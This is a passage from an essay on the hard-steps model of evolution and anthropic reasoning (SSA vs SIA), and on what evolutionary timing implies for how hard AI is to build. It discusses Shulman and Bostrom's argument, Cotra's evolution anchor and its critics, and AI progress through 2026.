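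Lineweaver and Davis thought abiogenesis happened too quickly to be one of the harder steps, and their argument has some merit. If life started within 100 million years, five hard steps would produce a start that early only 9 per cent of the time, and the factor would be 11. But the evidence that life started that early is much weaker than the evidence that it started within a few hundred million years.

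They thought the two arguments fit together, since life may be common and intelligence rare, and Carter treated this as one of the live possibilities. But each hard step after the origin of life makes intelligence rarer and also makes an early start less surprising if life is rare. Someone who is confident that there were many hard steps should therefore treat life's early date as weaker evidence that life is common.

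Carter was undecided whether abiogenesis was hard. A quick start on Earth favoured a five-step history in which abiogenesis was easy. He also took seriously a proposal by the physicist Paul Davies that life began on Mars, where conditions may have been better at first, and reached Earth on meteorites. In that case, abiogenesis could have taken a substantial fraction of a billion years, about as long as the other gaps, and would count as the first of six hard steps, making life of every kind very rare.

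### Estimating the rates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would typically take, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. They gave each expected time a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, about the time bacteria take to divide, to 10¹⁰ billion years. They allowed for observer selection as Spiegel and Turner did.

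One model has three steps: life by 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei by 1.8 billion years ago, and intelligence now. Before accounting for these dates, the model assigned a 27 per cent probability to rates that give a planet like the Earth a better than 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. Accounting for the dates reduced that probability to 0.2 per cent. The probability of rates that give a better than one in a trillion chance fell from 51 to 6 per cent. Steps that took hundreds of millions or billions of years cannot plausibly have had expected times of a thousand years, so the dates rule out the fast rates but not the slow ones.

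The conclusion that intelligence is rare depends on allowing for very long waiting times, so the upper limit of the prior matters a great deal, as it did for Spiegel and Turner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that the limit on each step's expected time would have to be about 40 billion years or lower for the three-step model to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance on a planet like the Earth. They considered this limit unreasonably low because nobody knows how these transitions happened.

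Their result for the origin of life was much less definite. When they allowed abiogenesis to have taken anywhere from no time to 900 million years, the dates were compatible with both common and rare life, though intelligence still came out as rare. They estimated that evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would be enough to show that abiogenesis is not extremely rare.

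Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also identified an assumption about observers that would overturn their conclusion. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Weighting the rates this way removes the extremely slow ones. They set SIA aside because it also makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence, but they did not claim to have refuted it.

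Small, dim stars called red dwarfs pose another difficulty for the hard-steps model. The chance of completing n hard steps increases as Tⁿ, where T is the time available, and red dwarfs last about a trillion years. Hard steps should therefore succeed far more often on their planets than on planets of stars like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the advantage at between four and ten orders of magnitude. They inferred that something must make red-dwarf planets more than 10,000 times less hospitable, and offered this as a test of the model, because if those planets turn out to be as habitable as Earth, it will be hard to explain why humans orbit the Sun.

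### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether any of the steps were hard. Biologists often infer that an innovation is improbable if it seems to have happened only once, but other lineages may have made it and then died out without a trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the capture that gave rise to the chloroplasts of algae and plants. Biologists had long believed that such a capture had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second capture.

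An innovation can also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to evolve it may occupy the niche and outcompete newcomers, or change the environment so much that it can't evolve again. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by changes in the environment. Cells with nuclei probably needed some oxygen, which did not become a stable part of the atmosphere until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Humans need more than half of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago. On this view, humans appeared fairly soon after the Earth became fit for them, and Carter was wrong to think that nothing could have delayed them. Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have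 not falsified it. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any single transition might have had to wait for a suitable environment. But he objects that the gaps between transitions are roughly as long as the time Earth has left, which he considers a remarkable coincidence unless there were hard steps. Observer selection explains why the delays did not last longer than Earth's habitable period, but not why they took up most of it rather than a hundredth. Mills and colleagues could answer that geological processes work on timescales of billions of years. Hanson also asks why the visible universe seems empty if nothing on the way to intelligence was improbable. Mills and colleagues reply that searches for other civilisations have covered very little of it.

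Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) offer a different defence, based on how the transitions work. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, they conjecture that the hard steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original pair. Each needed a code and the machinery for interpreting it to arise together, since neither is useful alone. But if those were the only two hard steps, life would start within 0.3 billion years on just 11 per cent of successful planets.

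Whether hard steps or environmental delays made intelligence late matters less than one might expect for judging how easily life starts. A long fixed delay after the first life reduced Kipping's 13:1 to about 5:1. If the path instead includes 3 billion years of delay and one later hard step, a start within 0.3 billion years favours easy life by a factor of about 4, the same as with five hard steps. Life's early start would be stronger evidence if the delay passed whether or not life existed, as with the slow cooling of the Earth's interior, because life could then start late without delaying observers. But the oxygen in the air came from photosynthesis, so at least part of the delay probably had to follow the origin of life.

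## From evolutionary timing to the difficulty of AI

Forecasters of artificial intelligence also care how hard intelligence was to evolve. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce it too. He compared this with flight, since people could see from birds, bats and insects that flying was possible long before anybody built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more formal version of the argument in 2010, concluding that people can probably build human-level AI before long.

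Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this argument. The argument from problem difficulty is that if evolution, a blind search, found intelligence without much trouble, the problem can't be extremely difficult, and engineers will probably solve it by one method or another. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers could produce intelligence by evolving programs on fast computers, which requires an extra premise about computing power.

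Both versions assume that if evolution produced human intelligence, it was "non-hard" for evolution to do so. Shulman and Bostrom test this premise with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. In either scenario, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced its ancestors, so we can't tell from our own existence which scenario is true. The difference matters to an engineer because, in Hard Intelligence, a faithful rerun of evolution on one simulated planet would almost certainly fail.

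### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

That verdict on our existence depends on a disputed rule. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know the set-up and learn that your room number is ten or lower. How did the coin land?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you learn your room number, SSA makes heads and tails equally likely. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so once you learn that your number is low, the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist,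 so tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads. The low room number is evidence for heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every member of the class comes from a planet where it evolved. Traits that observers could have evolved without, such as echolocation, are different. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent of planets with observers and that it exists on all of them. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Shulman draws the same contrast in his slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* We can sensibly infer from the existence of sonar that it isn't ridiculously hard to evolve, but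 the same inference about intelligence is suspect.

SIA instead strongly favours Non-hard Intelligence, which implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. If the two scenarios start out equally likely, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Biological evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion would make no practical difference. The preference for easier evolution has a limit, because under SIA only observers who share our evidence count. Humans appeared late and see no sign of aliens, which counts against intelligence evolving very quickly and everywhere. But Hard Intelligence still has a negligible probability.

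The shared premise is therefore safe for anyone who accepts SIA, though Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under SSA, support for the premise has to come from the evolutionary record.

### Clever animals and recent steps

For observers to exist, the steps to intelligence need to have happened only among their own ancestors. Evidence from a second origin of life would therefore avoid the selection effect, as does evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait.

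The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes. If reaching this level of ability from a wormlike ancestor had been extraordinarily hard, we would expect to find it only in our own line.

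Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus or crow brains may work in a way that evolution could not have extended to the human level, much as a chess program can beat any human and still be useless for anything else. They add that the wormlike ancestor may have had some lucky feature that all its clever descendants inherited. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom also say that nervous systems evolved only once.

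No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so we can't use convergence to judge how hard the last stretch of its evolution was. The absence of rivals is also little evidence that this stretch was hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom instead use timing. They adopt Carter and Hanson's hard-steps model, in which the time left in the habitable window makes more than about seven hard steps unlikely. Those few steps should be scattered over billions of years, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

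The random-points version of the model gives an idea of how strong this evidence is. If five hard steps followed the origin of life over 4.1 billion years, and the last has only just finished, with human intelligence, the chance that any of the other four fell within the past 6 million years is about 0.6 per cent. The chance rises to 8 per cent for the past 85 million years, Shulman's upper figure for the age of primates, and to 44 per cent for the 560 million years since the ancestor we share with octopuses. Under this model, a second hard step in recent human evolution is very unlikely, but one could easily have occurred somewhere in the history of brains.

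One hard step is also enough to make the premise false, because the dates limit the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Ege Erdil is more hopeful in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, where he suggests that apes became humans too quickly for the change to have been a hard step. Whether he is right depends on which animals could have taken that step. If only the ancestor we share with chimpanzees could have, a hard step would have been about equally likely to finish at any time in the following 1.1 billion years, with only about a 1 in 180 chance of finishing within the first 6 million. But if crows, elephants and octopuses were also possible starting points, hundreds of millions of years had passed without the step being completed, and it may have been extremely hard.

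Shulman and Bostrom describe the evidence under SSA as mixed, with "perhaps moderate support" for the premise, which seems fair. The timing is strong evidence against the idea that brains needed hundreds of lucky inventions, and convergent evolution is evidence that getting from worms to crows was not extremely hard. But there could still be a single extremely hard step between crows and humans.

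### What the date of life's origin adds

None of this uses the date at which life began. Shulman and Bostrom cite neither Lineweaver and Davis nor Spiegel and Turner. In their argument, abiogenesis appears only in a list of developments whose difficulty might be hidden by selection effects, along with nervous systems, cells with nuclei and the layout of the Solar System. Their two scenarios start from planets that already have life, so intelligence could be non-hard in their sense even if life itself were extremely rare.

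Engineers don't have to recreate life to build AI. Shulman makes this point about early evolutionary steps in general, noting that nobody needs to invent multicellular bodies because we already have computers. The difficulty of abiogenesis therefore matters only indirectly, through where the hard steps lie. The time left in the habitable window gives a rough limit on the total number of hard steps, so if abiogenesis was one of them, fewer remain for the evolution of brains. An early start suggests that abiogenesis was easy, which leaves more of the hard steps for later. If anything, this slightly weakens the evolutionary argument for AI.

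Life's early start has only a tiny effect on the chance that a hard step other than the last has happened since our common ancestor with octopuses. With five hard steps in total, that chance is the 44 per cent given above if all five came after abiogenesis, and 36 per cent if abiogenesis was one of them. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance is 40 per cent. Life's early start favours easy abiogenesis by about four to one, which raises the chance to about 43 per cent.

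Life's early start could support the argument only if an easy first step made later steps more likely to be easy. There is little reason to expect this, because the chemistry of the first cells has little in common with the wiring of brains.

### Evolution as a computing budget

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimate this by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, the total would be 10²⁴. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about 1 to 10¹⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on the detail, and simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the requirement by 10⁹. They give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, though these inputs put the lower end nearer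 10³⁴.

Over a year, that rate adds up to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations; such totals are usually written as FLOP, without the final S. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and Shulman and Bostrom judged that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

Engineers could certainly do better than nature. Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it consisted of contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that this version of the argument would succeed and fell back on the version based on problem difficulty.

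Eight years later, the influential forecast *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the same kind of number to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, roughly one able to speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra used six comparisons with biology. The one requiring the most computation, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. She took that period as about 10¹⁶ seconds and assumed that 10²¹ creatures the size of nematode worms were alive at a typical moment, each performing 10⁴ operations a second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period, which is towards the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

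Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, and put another 10 per cent on the possibility that training would take even more. She does not mention observation selection effects when deriving or weighting the anchor. The omission matters because people use the figure as an upper bound on what general intelligence would require. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022), for example, describes it this way.

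Erdil objects that 10⁴¹ FLOP may not be an upper bound at all. If evolution ran on a vast number of planets and succeeded on very few, then 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the computation on one planet where it succeeded. A forecaster who wants to be sure of success must also count the computation on the planets where it failed. The simplest correction is to divide 10⁴¹ by the chance that evolution succeeds on a single planet. Nobody knows that chance, and the selection effect obscures it.

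Erdil then softened the objection by noting that running one evolution for longer takes much less computation than running many in parallel, because the chance of completing N hard steps rises as the Nth power of the time available. He took a figure of one success per 10²⁰ planets from Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations. Raising the chance to roughly even takes 10^(20/N) times as long. For ten hard steps that is a factor of 100, which would raise the anchor to 10⁴³ FLOP. Five steps would raise it to 10⁴⁵, and one step to 10⁶¹.

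The correction is only as reliable as the figure of 10²⁰. With the odds in Hard Intelligence and five hard steps, the factor would be 10²⁰⁰, and Erdil concedes that the number of failed planets could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe. The correction also treats all hard steps alike, but a forecaster should count only those that engineers would have to repeat. For example, the anchor needs no correction if intelligent life is rare because cells seldom form.

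In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the ceiling from the sunlight reaching the Earth. They calculated that, at the efficiency of a living body, this sunlight could have powered at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure. This is a useful check on how much computation evolution did here, but it doesn't measure how lucky the Earth was. In their list of criticisms, they allow up to six extra orders of magnitude for selection effects.

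### When engineers succeed

AI developers have not come close to these budgets. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ operations a second, the Grok 4 run equals about 50 seconds of animal evolution.

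The models can do far more than the computation used to train them would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, uses measurements by the evaluator METR to show that AI systems could by then do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were about to reach those that take a day. Cotra had already made this kind of comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Training it took less computation than one second of evolution, and on the evolution anchor it should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

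Cotra's own forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. The anchors mattered much less, since keeping only the most plausible one, a model comparable to the human brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

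Progress in AI provides evidence that human evolution could not. Any civilisation that asks how hard intelligence is to produce must have intelligent ancestors, but it need not have capable machines, and Moravec had none when he asked the question in 1976. If useful designs for intelligence were so rare that no practical search could find them, anyone asking the question would still have intelligent ancestors, but their AI projects would keep failing. Progress in AI is therefore much more probable if the engineering problem is tractable, and no selection effect cancels this difference in probability.

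AI progress is weaker evidence about evolution, because engineers had brains to study and train language models on enormous quantities of human writing, which is itself a product of evolved intelligence. As Shulman points out, people also find some things easy that evolution finds very hard, such as nuclear fission and supersonic flight. Designers who can draw on existing knowledge might therefore get past a barrier that stopped evolution on nearly every planet. AI progress does count against the most pessimistic version of Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs hardly exist, but AI companies would see much the same progress if such designs exist and blind selection seldom reaches them.

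That distinction hardly matters for forecasting AI. Shulman's slides list two kinds of evidence about when AI will arrive: how good people are at solving AI problems, and how hard the problems are. When he and Bostrom wrote, there was little evidence of the first kind, so forecasts had to rely heavily on evolution. They also remarked that enough optimism about programmers would make the evolutionary argument "otiose", or superfluous, because we could then expect programmers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. By 2026, a good deal of direct evidence supports that optimism.

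The evolutionary argument still has some use for abilities that machines lack. Cotra thought in 2020 that learning new skills as efficiently as a person might be one of them, since evolution had tuned that ability over hundreds of millions of generations. If engineers failed for long enough to build such an ability, they would want to know whether blind search could find it with a feasible amount of computation. Convergent evolution would be the best guide, because blind search is more likely to find an ability that octopuses and crows evolved separately than one that only humans have.
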